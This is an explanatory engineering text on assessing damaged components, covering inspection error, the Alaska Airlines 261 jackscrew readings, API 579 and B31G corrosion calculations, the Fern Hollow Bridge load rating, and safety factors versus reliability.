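A pump test measures capacity directly because it records the flow the pump delivers, which is what the reactor needs. Engineers cannot test a corroded vessel or a cracked pipe by subjecting it to an accident, so they measure the damage and calculate the remaining strength from it. Any error in the measurement therefore affects the judgment of whether the component is operable. Engineers need to know what kind of damage they have, how large it is, what caused it and whether other components have it too.

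### Type and cause

The calculation depends on the type of damage. In oil, chemical and paper plants, engineers often use a fitness-for-service standard, API 579, which has separate parts for general thinning, local thinning, pitting and cracks. In *Evaluation of Thinning in Continuous Digesters with Fitness-for-Service Methods*, Perkins applies this standard to the tall pressure vessels in which pulp mills cook wood. If the wall has thinned evenly, the engineer may take about 15 scattered thickness readings and work mainly from their average. If the thinning is local, the engineer has to take readings in ordered lines along and around the vessel and build a profile of the thinnest path, because scattered readings can miss the deepest point.

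In one of Perkins's examples, the wall should be at least 1.141 inches thick. The readings average 1.134 inches, and the lowest is 1.050. If the wall has thinned evenly, it is on average only 0.007 inch short. But if the lowest reading comes from a separate hollow, that spot is 0.091 inch short, which the average doesn't show, and the engineer has to map the hollow before calculating anything.

The cause of the damage determines whether it will grow. A gouge from a dropped tool usually won't, while a corrosion pit of the same depth may deepen as long as the liquid that caused it remains. The owner of the digester wanted to run it for another year before repairing it, so the assessment allowed for a further 0.015 inch of loss, based on past corrosion rates. That allowance depends on the same process continuing at the same rate. Perkins warns that local rates are harder to establish where flowing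 liquid erodes the metal as well as corroding it. The simplest API 579 method for pitting can be used only if the pitting has stopped.

### What an inspection can miss

Engineers look for hidden damage with *non-destructive examination*, which includes ultrasound, X-rays and other methods that leave the component intact. The NRC calls the response from an examination, such as an ultrasonic echo, an "indication". A "flaw" is an imperfection that the examination can detect, and a "defect" is a flaw that is unacceptable for continued service. By these definitions, a crack too small to detect is not a flaw, although it can still grow.

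*Probability of detection* is the share of flaws of a given size that a method finds. Suppose an ultrasonic examination finds half of all cracks 1 mm deep, 90 per cent of those 3 mm deep and nearly all of those 6 mm deep. If it finds nothing, a 6 mm crack is very unlikely, but a 1 mm crack is still possible. A careful engineer would therefore calculate the strength assuming the component has the largest crack the examination could plausibly have missed, perhaps 3 mm. Examining it again with the same equipment may add little, because both examinations can miss a crack at an awkward angle to the beam. The visual checks on the MD-11 engine mounts were an extreme case, because they had almost no chance of finding a crack while the bearing race was still in one piece.

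When an examination finds a flaw, it may get the size wrong. Pipeline operators send inspection tools through the pipe with the oil or gas to measure the wall from inside. Suppose such a tool reports corrosion 40 per cent of the way through the wall, and is specified to give 80 per cent of its depth readings within ten percentage points of the true depth. If errors in either direction are equally likely, about one in ten spots with that reading is more than 50 per cent deep. An operator with 200 such spots should expect about 20 to be that deep, but won't know which.

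An engineer who used the reported 40 per cent would have an even chance of overestimating the pipe's strength, which is far from reasonable assurance. The calculation should use the worst size consistent with the reading, which depends on the confidence required. Assuming 50 per cent leaves a one-in-ten chance that the corrosion is deeper, and assuming about 58 per cent leaves a one-in-a-hundred chance if the errors follow a bell curve. The wall thickness needs the same care. Corrosion halfway through a 10 mm wall leaves 5 mm of metal, but only 4.5 mm if the wall there was originally 9 mm thick.

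Operators who use the worst size will dig up and repair some pipe that was sound. They can reduce these unnecessary repairs by measuring more accurately, for instance by exposing a few corroded spots and measuring them by hand. As with methods for calculating demand, they should choose the confidence level before the readings arrive.

### The 1997 readings on an Alaska Airlines jackscrew

The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) gives a detailed account of a measurement close to a limit. On the aircraft, an MD-83, a long screw turning inside a nut moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps hold the nose at the right angle. The aluminium bronze nut was the only part of this jackscrew assembly that wore significantly. If its threads failed, nothing else in the design could prevent the catastrophic effects.

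Mechanics assessed the wear indirectly by measuring *end play*, the distance the screw can move within the nut. They pulled the stabiliser down with a restraining fixture, which reversed the load on the screw, and read the movement on a dial gauge. A new assembly has an end play of 0.003 to 0.010 inch. The airline had to replace any assembly that exceeded the manufacturer's limit of 0.040 inch.

On 27 September 1997, at the airline's base in Oakland, California, a mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inch, the maximum allowed. They still reported it as a discrepancy, and the planned action was to replace the nut. The inspector told investigators that he had wondered how much more wear would exceed the limit, with the next check two years away. The mechanic said he had never seen so much wear, even on aircraft three times as old.

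The airline did not keep spare jackscrews in stock, and the engineering order cited on the work card was for a different aircraft model. By 29 September, a shift note described the next day's planned departure as doubtful. On the 30th, the lead mechanic on the night shift crossed out the replacement and ordered a recheck. A different mechanic and inspector measured 0.033 inch five times, with results within a thousandth of an inch of each other. The aircraft left at three in the morning on 2 October. The lead mechanic later said nobody should have written up the discrepancy, because 0.040 inch was within the limit. The NTSB agreed the airline could return the aircraft to service with either reading.

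The choice of reading still affected the estimated wear rate. The aircraft had flown 17,699 hours. Where NTSB investigators had no record of the end play when new, they assumed 0.007 inch. On that assumption, a reading of 0.033 inch meant average wear of about 0.0015 inch per 1,000 hours, close to the MD-80 average of 0.0013 that airlines had reported to the manufacturer in 1991. A reading of 0.040 inch meant about 0.0019, more than 40 per cent above that average, and would have given the airline a reason to ask why this nut was wearing so fast. Earlier readings might have shown whether the wear was speeding up, but airlines did not then have to record end play that was within limits.

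On 31 January 2000, nearly 9,000 flight hours after the recheck, the remaining threads sheared off in flight. The stabiliser jammed, then broke free, and the aircraft dived into the Pacific off California. All 88 people on board died, according to the NTSB.

### Repeating a test until it passes

American nuclear plants may not clear a failed test simply by repeating it, because repeated testing makes a deficient component more likely to pass by chance. Suppose the emergency cooling pump must deliver 500 gallons a minute but delivers 495, and random error in the gauge has a standard deviation of ten gallons a minute. One test has about a 31 per cent chance of showing 500 or more. If the crew may test up to five times and stop at the first pass, the chance of passing rises to 84 per cent, even though the pump has not changed.

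Averaging repeated readings helps if the crew decides in advance how many to take and uses all of them. The average of five has a typical error of about 4.5 gallons, compared with ten for a single reading. But averaging reduces only random error. If the gauge always reads 15 gallons too high, the average will also be 15 gallons too high. Recalibration can expose that fault because it compares the gauge with a known standard, but the crew must declare the pump inoperable first.

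Testing can also alter the component. The NRC warns that repeated tests may amount to "preconditioning", in which testing leaves a component in better condition than the condition the crew needed to assess. For example, a sticking valve may move freely on the third attempt and stick again a month later.

The 1997 recheck did not clearly breach this principle, because the first reading had not failed. But the work card gave no reason for the 0.007 inch difference, and the mechanics had lubricated the stabiliser between the two checks. The five matching results showed that the second team could repeat its own measurement, but not that the first team had made a mistake.

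Later readings at the same airline show that such agreement proves little. In 2002 mechanics measured an end play of 0.001 inch on two jackscrews, about eight times on one and six on the other. That reading is below the minimum for a new assembly. NTSB investigators concluded that the mechanics must have turned the restraining fixture the wrong way. On another aircraft, checked soon after the crash, three readings in a row were 0.082 inch with the fixture tightened to 250 inch-pounds. At 275 inch-pounds, the readings were between 0.051 and 0.0525 inch. The procedure allowed both settings. A laboratory check after cleaning gave 0.048 inch.

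### How reliable the gauge was

After the crash, the FAA required end play checks every 2,000 flight hours, and the NTSB analysed 3,174 of the measurements from 1,493 aircraft. End play should have grown by only about 0.002 inch between checks, so successive readings on the same aircraft should have been close. The correlation was 0.55 between the first and second readings and 0.42 between the second and third, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Correlations are also low when the true values are similar, so these figures alone do not show how large the errors were. The NTSB put the errors at up to 0.030 inch in either direction. It found that nobody had validated the procedure and that its reliability was low.

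The airline's fixture may have added to the error. The NTSB concluded that Alaska had made the fixture in-house and that it did not meet Boeing's specifications, although the airline maintained that it was a genuine Douglas part. In tests, similar fixtures sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inch too low. With an error of that size, the true end play at the first 1997 reading would have been 0.045 inch, over the limit. The board could not determine whether the fixture had affected either reading.

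Some evidence supports the lead mechanic. For 64 jackscrews, investigators could compare the reading on the aircraft with one taken in a workshop, where conditions are easier to control. The reading on the aircraft was higher in 45 cases and lower in only 13, so he had grounds to suspect that 0.040 was too high. However, airlines had removed many of these jackscrews because of high readings, and a group selected that way will contain more overestimates than the fleet as a whole. His recheck also used the same procedure, which had the same sources of error.

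With a possible error of 0.030 inch, the true end play could have been as high as 0.070 inch on the first reading and 0.063 on the second, so neither reading showed that the jackscrew was within its limit of 0.040. But if mechanics always allowed for that error, only a jackscrew that measured 0.010 inch or less would pass, and that is the most end play a new one may have. Mechanics using a gauge this inaccurate could not enforce the limit without condemning nearly every jackscrew in service. The airline's better option was to remove the assembly and measure it in a workshop, although this would have meant a longer delay.

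### Why the threads wore out

Even with an end play of 0.070 inch, the nut would have been strong enough to fly that day. The FAA later cited an analysis in which a jackscrew worn beyond 0.080 inch could still carry the highest load expected in service. In the NTSB's study, the threads began to deform and slip at about 0.093 inch of wear. If the first 1997 reading was right, the nut must have worn by about 0.006 inch or more per 1,000 hours after that to reach this point before the crash, roughly three times its earlier average. Even with a more accurate gauge, the airline could not have predicted this faster wear without knowing its cause.

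The NTSB ruled out the type of grease, the finish of the screw, foreign debris and abnormal loads, and attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication. It found no effective lubrication on the threads at the time of the accident. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads, a detail absent from the board's formal findings. In 1984 the manufacturer had examined three assemblies that wore out early, found dry grease in the passages of two, and told airlines that poor lubrication was the most probable cause.

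Other causes can produce the same reading. On a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, blasting grit in the grease wore one nut at 0.015 inch per 1,000 hours, about 15 times the expected rate. If two jackscrews both measured 0.035 inch, the one wearing at the expected rate would reach the limit after another 5,000 hours, while the one with grit in its grease would reach it after about 330.

### Looking for the same damage elsewhere

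Engineers also use the cause to decide where else to look, and so establish the extent of condition. On 9 February 2000, nine days after the crash, fleet inspections found metal shavings around the jackscrews of two more Alaska MD-83s. Laboratory checks later measured end play of 0.053 and 0.048 inch. Each aircraft had flown only about 10,000 hours. The NTSB found no explanation for the wear except missed or inadequate lubrication. The airline had last lubricated both jackscrews at its Oakland and San Francisco bases, where it also serviced the aircraft that crashed.

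A search for other worn jackscrews in September 1997 would probably have missed these two. At the rate the accident aircraft flew, 10,000 hours takes a little over two and a half years, so both would have been nearly new then. A search based on the cause would have started with how the two bases lubricated jackscrews, and could have protected aircraft that had no measurable damage yet.

When a measuring tool is faulty, the extent of condition includes every component that mechanics have passed with it, because each may have been measured wrongly. In August 2000 Alaska Airlines told the FAA that its home-made fixtures might give wrong readings and temporarily grounded 18 of its 34 MD-80s. It rechecked the aircraft with fixtures made by Boeing, and all 18 were within the limit.

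## Calculating the capacity that is left

Once engineers have measured the damage, they can calculate how much load the component can still bear. For thinned or pitted pressure vessels, API 579 uses a *remaining strength factor*, which is the load at which the damaged component would collapse divided by the load at which it would collapse if undamaged. Collapse means the metal stretches so much that the component can carry no more load. Inspectioneering's *What is the "Remaining Strength Factor"?* gives the example of a cylinder that would fail at 400 psi if undamaged and at 300 psi with a thin patch in its wall. Its factor is 300 divided by 400, or 0.75.

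The standard recommends a minimum remaining strength factor of 0.90, and a vessel that reaches it may keep its rated pressure. If a vessel falls short, the owner can run it at a lower pressure. *Which Procedures for Fitness-for-Service Assessment* (Wintle, 2003) gives this pressure as the rated pressure multiplied by the factor and divided by 0.90. The cylinder's factor is 0.75, so a rating of 100 psi becomes 100 × 0.75 / 0.90, or 83 psi.

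A vessel can lose a tenth of its strength and keep its full rating because its designers set the rating far below the pressure at which it would fail. At 100 psi, the undamaged cylinder had a safety factor of 4. With the thin patch, the factor would be 3 at 100 psi and is 3.6 at 83 psi. Any vessel derated under this rule keeps nine-tenths of its original safety factor, as this one does, however bad the damage. According to Perkins, the 0.90 comes from burst tests, in which researchers pressurise damaged vessels until they fail.

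The remaining strength factor compares a component only with its own undamaged state. A vessel with a factor of 0.95 could still be inoperable if its designers had overestimated its strength, or if a new safety analysis had raised the demand on it.

### Three levels of assessment

For most kinds of damage, API 579 offers three levels of calculation. Level 1 lets inspectors on site decide quickly from a few measurements. Level 2 is for qualified engineers, and Level 3 is for specialists with detailed data and a computer model. Each level is less cautious than the one below it. Wintle justifies this by saying that the engineer at a higher level knows more about the equipment, the damage and the margin.

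The pulp digester whose wall averaged 1.134 inches shows how the level can change the result. Another year's corrosion of 0.015 inch would reduce the average to 1.119 inches. The wall fails Level 1, which requires the full code minimum of 1.141 inches. With the same readings, it passes Level 2 only because that level accepts nine-tenths of the original strength, which lowers the required average to 1.027 inches. The thinnest spot must also keep at least half the code minimum, and at 1.035 inches it does.

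At Level 2, the engineer assesses a local thin patch by dividing the measured profile into short sections, calculating the remaining strength factor for every combination of them and using the lowest. At Level 3, engineers usually build a *finite element model*, which divides the component into many small pieces and calculates how they deform together. In the simplest version, the steel stretches in proportion to the load. The most accurate version follows the steel's real behaviour up to failure. The engineer must also consider other types of failure, such as buckling and fatigue.

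An owner whose vessel fails at Level 1 can try Level 2 and then Level 3. This is easier to defend than repeating a failed test until it passes, because Level 1 rejects some sound equipment by design and Level 3 requires information that the inspector on site did not have. But a Level 3 result depends on many choices by the person who built the model, and fewer people can check those choices.

### A corroded pipe

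Pipeline engineers have their own formulas for corrosion, including B31G, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes. Operators found it too cautious, and researchers developed a less cautious version, Modified B31G. Both start from an equation that Technical Toolboxes' *The Development of the Modified B31G Criterion, RSTRENG* quotes from a report by John Kiefner and Paul Vieth. The engineer needs the pipe's diameter *D*, wall thickness *t* and yield strength (the stress at which the steel starts to stretch permanently), and the length *L* and greatest depth *d* of the corrosion.

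The calculation starts with the *flow stress*, an estimate of the stress at which the steel gives way. Steel hardens as it stretches, so the flow stress is higher than the yield strength, and Modified B31G adds 10,000 psi. The next step is to estimate how much metal has gone. A corroded patch is rarely as deep at its edges as in the middle, so the formula counts 85 per cent of the greatest depth along the whole length. Finally, the engineer allows for bulging. Pressure pushes a thin patch outward, which raises the stress in it, and a long patch bulges more than a short one. The *Folias factor*, *M*, represents this effect:

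M = √(1 + 0.6275z − 0.003375z²), where z = L² ÷ (D × t) and is no more than 50

failure stress = flow stress × (1 − 0.85 d/t) ÷ (1 − 0.85 d/t ÷ M)

failure pressure = 2 × t × failure stress ÷ D

For example, a pipe is 30 inches in diameter, with a wall 0.375 inch thick and a yield strength of 52,000 psi. Corrosion 6 inches long extends 40 per cent of the way through the wall. z is 36 ÷ 11.25, or 3.2, M is 1.724, and the flow stress is 62,000 psi. The numerator of the fraction is 1 − 0.34, or 0.66, and the denominator is 1 − 0.34 ÷ 1.724, or 0.803. The pipe therefore keeps about 82 per cent of its strength, with a failure stress of about 50,970 psi and a failure pressure of about 1,274 psi.

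Suppose the operator may run the pipe at up to 72 per cent of its yield strength, or 936 psi. The safety factor is then 1,274 ÷ 936, or 1.36. Two required factors are in common use, 1.25 and 1.39, and the pipe meets only the first. To meet 1.39, the operator would have to lower the pressure to about 917 psi or repair the pipe.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Each row of the table after the first changes one input and keeps the operating pressure at 936 psi.

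| Pipe and corrosion | Failure pressure (psi) | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|
| 40% deep, 6 in long, yield strength 52,000 psi | 1,274 | 1.36 |
| 12 in long | 1,158 | 1.24 |
| 58% deep | 1,100 | 1.18 |
| Yield strength 42,000 psi | 1,069 | 1.14 |

Each of these changes is enough to fail the pipe at 1.25 as well. An engineer might assume a depth of 58 per cent for a reading of 40 per cent, to allow for the inspection tool's error. The last row could apply to an old pipe if its records named the wrong grade of steel.

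### How often the formula is wrong

*A Review of Methods for Assessing the Remaining Strength of Corroded Pipelines* (Chauhan and Brister, 2009) compared six formulas with a database of 313 burst tests. The pipes had real corrosion in 133 tests and machined damage in the other 180. Chauhan and Brister used the measured strength of each pipe and no safety factor, so that they were checking only the formulas. They excluded 20 doubtful early tests and one on a machined slit.

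In 66 tests, the steel failed at a lower pressure than Modified B31G predicted. Of those tests, 27 used rings cut from pipe, for which the formula was considered unsuitable, leaving 39. The original B31G, which is more cautious, overestimated the strength in only 19 tests. For the example pipe, the original formula gives about 1,221 psi, some 4 per cent lower than the modified one.

A third method, RSTRENG, overestimated the strength in 21 tests, but its predictions were the most consistent. It uses the depth of the corrosion all along its length, while the B31G formulas use only the maximum depth. Operators often don't have those measurements, because many inspection tools report only the corrosion's length and maximum depth.

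Most of the overestimates came from machined damage. A machined slot has a flat bottom, so counting 85 per cent of its depth understates the missing metal. Chauhan and Brister then repeated the comparison as operators use the formulas, with the specified minimum strength for each grade of steel and a safety factor of 1.25 or 1.39. They also counted the full depth of machined slots. With these changes, every pipe's burst pressure was above its calculated safe pressure.

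That is good evidence for the whole procedure, at least on pipes like those in the database. It also means that part of the safety factor is needed to cover cases in which the formula overestimates strength, so the example pipe's factor of 1.36 does not mean that it has 36 per cent spare capacity.

Engineers can also get different answers by choosing a different method, and there are several to choose from (Kiefner and Zelenak, *Comparison of the Accuracy of Nine Methods for Determining the Remaining Strength*). Wintle applied API 579 and its British counterpart, BS 7910, to the same pipe with a long corroded area. API 579 gave the higher remaining strength, mainly because the two standards start from different thicknesses. API 579 used the code minimum, 9.0 mm, and BS 7910 used the nominal wall, 9.8 mm. A wall corroded to 6.3 mm would have 70 per cent of the first thickness but 64 per cent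 of the second. BS 7910 also leaves the safety factor to the user, so an engineer needs to know which standard a strength figure came from before comparing it with a limit.

### Why cracks need another method

Corrosion tends to leave a hollow, while a crack has a sharp tip where stress concentrates. The B31G formulas assume that the steel will stretch until it collapses, so they contain no term for *toughness*, the steel's resistance to crack growth. If the steel is brittle, a crack can run through the wall at a load well below the one that would cause collapse. Many steels become more brittle in the cold, so a vessel that is safe when hot may fracture during a winter start-up.

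Engineers check for fracture and plastic collapse together on a *failure assessment diagram*. The vertical axis shows how close the crack is to fracture, as the stress intensity at the crack tip divided by the toughness. The stress intensity depends on the load and the crack size. The horizontal axis shows how close the component is to plastic collapse, as the load divided by the collapse load. A value of 1 on either axis would mean failure by that mechanism alone. A curve starts near 1 on the vertical axis and falls towards the right, and the component passes if its point lies inside the curve.

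Suppose a cracked vessel runs at 400 psi and would collapse at 500, and the stress intensity at the crack tip is 60 per cent of the steel's toughness. On the failure assessment diagram, the vessel's point is 0.8 across and 0.6 up. If the curve's height there is 0.81, the point lies below it and the vessel passes. If pressure is the only load, raising it by 15 per cent to 460 psi raises both values in proportion, to 0.92 and 0.69. If the curve's height at 0.92 is only 0.68, the vessel fails.

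The real limit on the pressure rise is below 15 per cent, because a crack is more dangerous in metal that is close to yielding. Separate checks would have put the limit too high, at 25 per cent for collapse and 67 per cent for fracture.

In API 579's simpler Level 1 check for cracks, inspectors look up the longest crack allowed for the vessel's material, wall thickness and lowest design temperature. If they can't measure the crack's depth reliably, they use a chart that assumes it goes all the way through the wall. The check works only for vessels built to the American code from listed steels, because the charts are based on the stresses and toughness that the code implies.

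### Where the formulas stop being valid

Components often have more than one kind of damage, such as a crack at the bottom of a corroded hollow. Garic (2020), in *FFS Forum*, explains that this is hard to assess because engineers judge the crack on the failure assessment diagram and the hollow by the remaining wall thickness, and the two results have no common scale. API 579 covers only some combinations. Passing each test separately isn't enough, since the thinner wall raises the stress on the crack.

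The shape of the component also matters. Most of the pipes in Chauhan and Brister's database had diameters between 40 and 80 times their wall thickness, so the example pipe, at exactly 80, is at the edge of that range. Modified B31G does not apply to corrosion deeper than 80 per cent of the wall, and the 85 per cent assumption is unsuitable for very long corrosion. Chauhan and Brister's comparison tests involved isolated damage under internal pressure, so they provide little evidence about a pipe that a landslide is bending, or about neighbouring pits that weaken each other. For vessels, Perkins lists further exclusions from the simpler levels of API 579, including sharp notches and loads that repeat often enough to cause fatigue.

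Steel can also fall outside the tested range. Chauhan and Brister had no burst tests of real corrosion in steel with a specified yield strength above 65,000 psi. LPC-1, a newer formula based on tough modern steel, overestimated the strength of most of the early pipes in the database. The researchers in those early tests had not recorded the damage accurately, but Chauhan and Brister expected the result because the old steel was less tough. An engineer who doesn't know what steel a pipe is made of cannot tell which of these problems applies, and should sample it or assume a weak grade.

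Few of these methods suit machinery. In a 2001 survey by the British research organisation TWI, companies reported assessing pumps and valves less often than vessels and pipes. Wintle suggests that this is because most procedures were written for equipment without moving parts.

### The Fern Hollow Bridge

On 28 January 2022 the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park, carrying a bus and four other vehicles. Another vehicle drove off the edge after the collapse began. Two people suffered serious injuries. NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) describes a calculation of the bridge's capacity that had three wrong inputs.

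Bridge engineers call this calculation a *load rating*. They work out how much the structure can carry in its present condition and subtract its own weight. The rest is available for traffic. An engineering firm rated the bridge in 2014, after an inspector questioned its stability, which led to a posted limit of 26 tons.

The firm assumed that the asphalt on the deck was 3 inches thick, as the inspection report stated. After the collapse, investigators found nearly twice that. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US agency that oversees bridge inspection, calculated that the bridge's own weight was 17.2 per cent higher than the firm had assumed. The city's paving records were too poor to show when the extra asphalt was laid, so some of it may have been added after 2014.

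The firm also made an error in calculating the strength of the bridge's four slanting steel legs. A leg under load can bow sideways and buckle, more easily if its supports let it turn or sway. Engineers allow for this with a *k-factor*, which converts the real length of a column into an effective length. In a slender column, doubling the effective length cuts the buckling load to a quarter. The braces between the legs had corroded until they no longer worked, and cables had taken their place. The firm rightly assumed that the braces gave no support, but it used a k-factor for legs held firmly at both ends and from the sides. The cables could not provide that support.

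The firm also averaged the steel loss over the whole length of each leg. Suppose corrosion has removed half the steel along one foot of a 50-foot leg. The average loss is 1 per cent, but the leg has lost half its steel at the point where it is most likely to fail. FHWA accepted this method for studying how the whole leg behaved, but the method could not show the weakness around a hole. Inspectors had photographed a hole 11 inches square in the southwest leg in 2013.

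Correcting any one of these inputs would have lowered the rating. The NTSB found that correcting all three would have brought the rating below 3 tons, and the rules would then have required the city to close the bridge. The bus on the bridge when it collapsed weighed about 22 tons, within the posted limit.

The error in asphalt thickness mattered least. In a finite element model, the bridge without corrosion could carry that morning's traffic even with twice the asphalt. The corroded southwest leg could not support the state's legal loads with either thickness of asphalt.

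The calculation did not include the part that broke first, a tie plate. This short piece of steel held the two sides of the southwest leg together near its foot, and corrosion had removed about 87.5 per cent of its cross-section. The engineer who planned the inspections thought the legs were only in compression, so he left them off the list of parts whose failure in tension could bring down the bridge. But the leg changed angle near its foot, which put the tie plate in tension. Inspectors had not measured how much of the plate was left, and nobody had calculated what it could carry.

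The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of the tie plate from corrosion, after the city repeatedly failed to act on recommended repairs. It listed the incorrect load rating as a contributing factor. Pittsburgh has since paid for new ratings of its other bridges. It closed the Charles Anderson Bridge in February 2023 because of deterioration and its new rating, and restricted lanes on two more.

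## Deciding how much margin is enough

The 30-inch corroded pipe has a safety factor of 1.36, which meets one common requirement but not the other. To judge whether a margin like that is enough, an engineer has to know why the designers provided it. Designers expect a component to lose some of its spare capacity with age. The rest protects against undiscovered mistakes and unexpected conditions.

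### Margin that engineers expect to lose

Nuclear plants keep large lead-acid batteries to supply essential equipment when other power fails. McDowall explains in *Aging Factors in Battery Sizing* that engineers following the recommended practice of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) calculate the capacity the load requires and multiply it by an ageing factor of 1.25. A battery reaches the end of its life when its capacity falls to 80 per cent of its rating. It can still just carry the full load then, because 80 per cent of 1.25 is 1.

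NRC's *Sizing of Large Lead-Acid Storage Batteries* (2023) endorses the 2020 edition of the IEEE practice, with some limitations. The nuclear industry also treats 80 per cent as the end of a battery's service life, according to *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2013) from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. A battery at 85 per cent has therefore lost only capacity its designers expected it to lose, and it can still supply about 6 per cent more than the load requires.

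The limit of 80 per cent depends on the factor of 1.25. *Battery Testing and Replacement Criteria* advises plants that used a smaller ageing factor to adjust the limit. With a factor of 1.10, for example, the battery could not meet its load below 91 per cent capacity.

Another reason to replace a lead-acid battery at 80 per cent is that its capacity declines gradually to about that point and then faster, and corrosion may make a cell fail suddenly. Even a plant that bought a battery with twice the capacity it needed would be unwise to wait until 50 per cent to replace it. Nickel-cadmium batteries decline more evenly, so their owners can choose a lower limit, such as 70 per cent with an ageing factor of 1.43.

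Engineers also need to know what the percentage measures. Many owners of backup power supplies for computers buy a battery that lasts 15 minutes at full load and replace it when it lasts only 12, which applies the 80 per cent rule to running time rather than power. Batteries deliver less energy when they discharge faster, and McDowall calculates that a battery that lasts 12 minutes has lost only about 7 per cent of the power it can supply. The true ageing factor is therefore 1.07, which in his opinion leads owners to replace ten-year batteries after six to eight years.

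The ageing allowance does not cover every way a battery can decline. McDowall describes a test of an old 48-volt battery whose best cell still had about 85 per cent of its capacity. Weaker cells failed during the discharge, and the battery lasted only 64 per cent of the nominal time. Nuclear plants therefore use more than one kind of test. EPRI describes a performance test, which tracks ageing against rated capacity, and a service test at every refuelling outage, which checks whether the battery can do its job in an accident.

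### Margin for the unknown

Most safety factors have a less specific purpose. The physicist Richard Feynman explains in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the safety factor in a bridge design allows for excess loads, loads nobody thought of and unexpected flaws in the material. An engineer who uses this margin to excuse a known defect no longer has it to cover those loads and flaws.

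Suppose the designers of a steel support chose a safety factor of 1.5 by multiplying 1.2, for loads heavier than expected, by 1.25, for steel weaker than specified. Corrosion then removes a fifth of the support's strength, which reduces the factor to 1.2. An operator who treats the remaining 20 per cent as spare overlooks that the steel could also be a fifth weaker than specified, which the designers had allowed for. If it is, the factor is 0.96 and the support fails under its expected load.

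The corrosion at the Fern Hollow Bridge was known, but nobody had noticed the extra asphalt or the error in the buckling calculation. The corrosion had removed the strength that might have compensated for both mistakes.

An operator can sometimes use part of the margin by removing the doubt it was meant to cover. If a laboratory tests a sample of the support's steel and finds it at full strength, most of the 1.25 is no longer needed. The operator can then use that strength to offset the corrosion without counting it twice. With corroded pipes, the operator still has to keep the part of the factor that covers errors in the strength formula.

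### Why equal safety factors can hide unequal risk

A safety factor compares a single number for capacity with a single number for demand, but both are uncertain. Suppose supports A and B each have an average capacity of 150 tons and must carry an average load of 100 tons in an accident. Both have a safety factor of 1.5 and a margin of 50 tons.

The difference is in the spread, which engineers usually measure with the *standard deviation*. In a bell-shaped, or normal, distribution, about two-thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the average. Support A has a standard deviation of 10 tons for both capacity and demand, while support B has 25 tons for capacity and 15 tons for demand.

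A support fails if its capacity turns out to be less than the demand. To find the probability of that, the engineer divides the average margin by the combined spread. The result, β, is the *reliability index*:

β = (average capacity − average demand) ÷ √(σC² + σD²)

failure probability = Φ(−β)

Here σC and σD are the standard deviations of capacity and demand. Φ(−β), which engineers look up in a table, is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its average.

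For support A, the combined spread is √(100 + 100), or 14.1 tons, and β is 3.54, which gives a failure probability of about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. For support B, the combined spread is √(625 + 225), or 29.2 tons, and β is 1.71, which gives a failure probability of about 0.04, or one in 23. Support B is about 200 times as likely to fail, although the safety factors are equal. To match A's failure probability without reducing B's spread, the owner would have to raise B's average capacity to about 203 tons, a safety factor of 2.0.

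This calculation assumes that the accident happens, as an operability decision requires. The engineer still has to argue whether a 96 per cent chance of success amounts to reasonable assurance.

The formula also makes assumptions that are often doubtful, including that capacity and demand are independent. If hot weather both weakens support B and increases its load, low capacity and high demand will tend to occur together. With a correlation of −0.5 between capacity and demand, the combined spread rises to 35 tons and the failure probability to about 0.08.

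The assumption of a normal distribution matters most when the calculated probability is very small. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that support A's records list the wrong steel and that its average capacity is really 110 tons, which would give it a 24 per cent chance of failing. Allowing for this possible error raises the overall failure probability about 13-fold, from 0.0002 to about 0.0026. An engineer who reports a failure probability of one in 5,000 is therefore also claiming to have ruled out mistakes much less likely than one in a hundred.

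### Why damage widens the spread

Damage usually makes capacity less certain as well as lower. An estimate of an undamaged pipe's strength depends mainly on its dimensions and its steel. Once the pipe has corroded, the estimate also depends on how deep the corrosion is, how fast it is growing and how well the formula represents the corrosion's shape, and each of these adds error.

The tool used to inspect the 30-inch pipe gave 80 per cent of its depth readings within ten percentage points of the true value. If its errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about eight percentage points. This measurement error, which does not arise for an undamaged pipe, produces a standard deviation of about 75 psi, or 6 per cent, in the calculated failure pressure of 1,274 psi. That figure excludes any error in the formula and any future growth.

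The uncertainty that damage adds can matter more than the strength it removes. Suppose a new support has an average capacity of 170 tons and faces an average demand of 100 tons, each with a standard deviation of 10 tons. Its chance of failing is below one in a million. If damage lowers the average capacity to 150 tons without changing the standard deviation, the chance rises to 0.0002. If the damage also raises the standard deviation of the capacity to 25 tons, the chance is about 0.03. Nearly all of the risk then comes from not knowing how bad the damage is.

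Better information can reverse much of this increase. Accurate measurement narrows the spread, and a load test can too. A support that has just held 130 tons almost certainly does not have a capacity of 110 tons, unless the test itself damaged it.

### Comparing margin with uncertainty

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have developed this comparison into a formal method, *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU). The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, but the laboratories still had to certify every year that the aging warheads would work. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), an audit for Congress, reports that Los Alamos and Livermore began developing QMU in 2001. Their experts draw up a "watch list" of the factors most critical to a weapon's performance. For each factor, they estimate how far it is from the point of failure and how uncertain that estimate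 is.

For example, the first stage of a warhead must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, *M*, is the best estimate of the energy the first stage releases at the low end of its operating range, minus the best estimate of the energy the second stage needs. The uncertainty, *U*, combines how much less energy the first stage might release than estimated with how much more the second stage might need. If *M* divided by *U* is greater than one, the warhead passes even when both estimates are wrong by the full amount allowed.

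If U is the sum of one standard deviation for capacity and one for demand, support A has an M/U of 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5, and support B has 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25. Unlike the safety factor, the ratio shows that B is closer to failure. The owner can raise the ratio by adding strength, which increases M, or by measuring better, which lowers U. If an inspection cut the standard deviation of B's capacity from 25 tons to 10, its ratio would rise to 2 without any repair.

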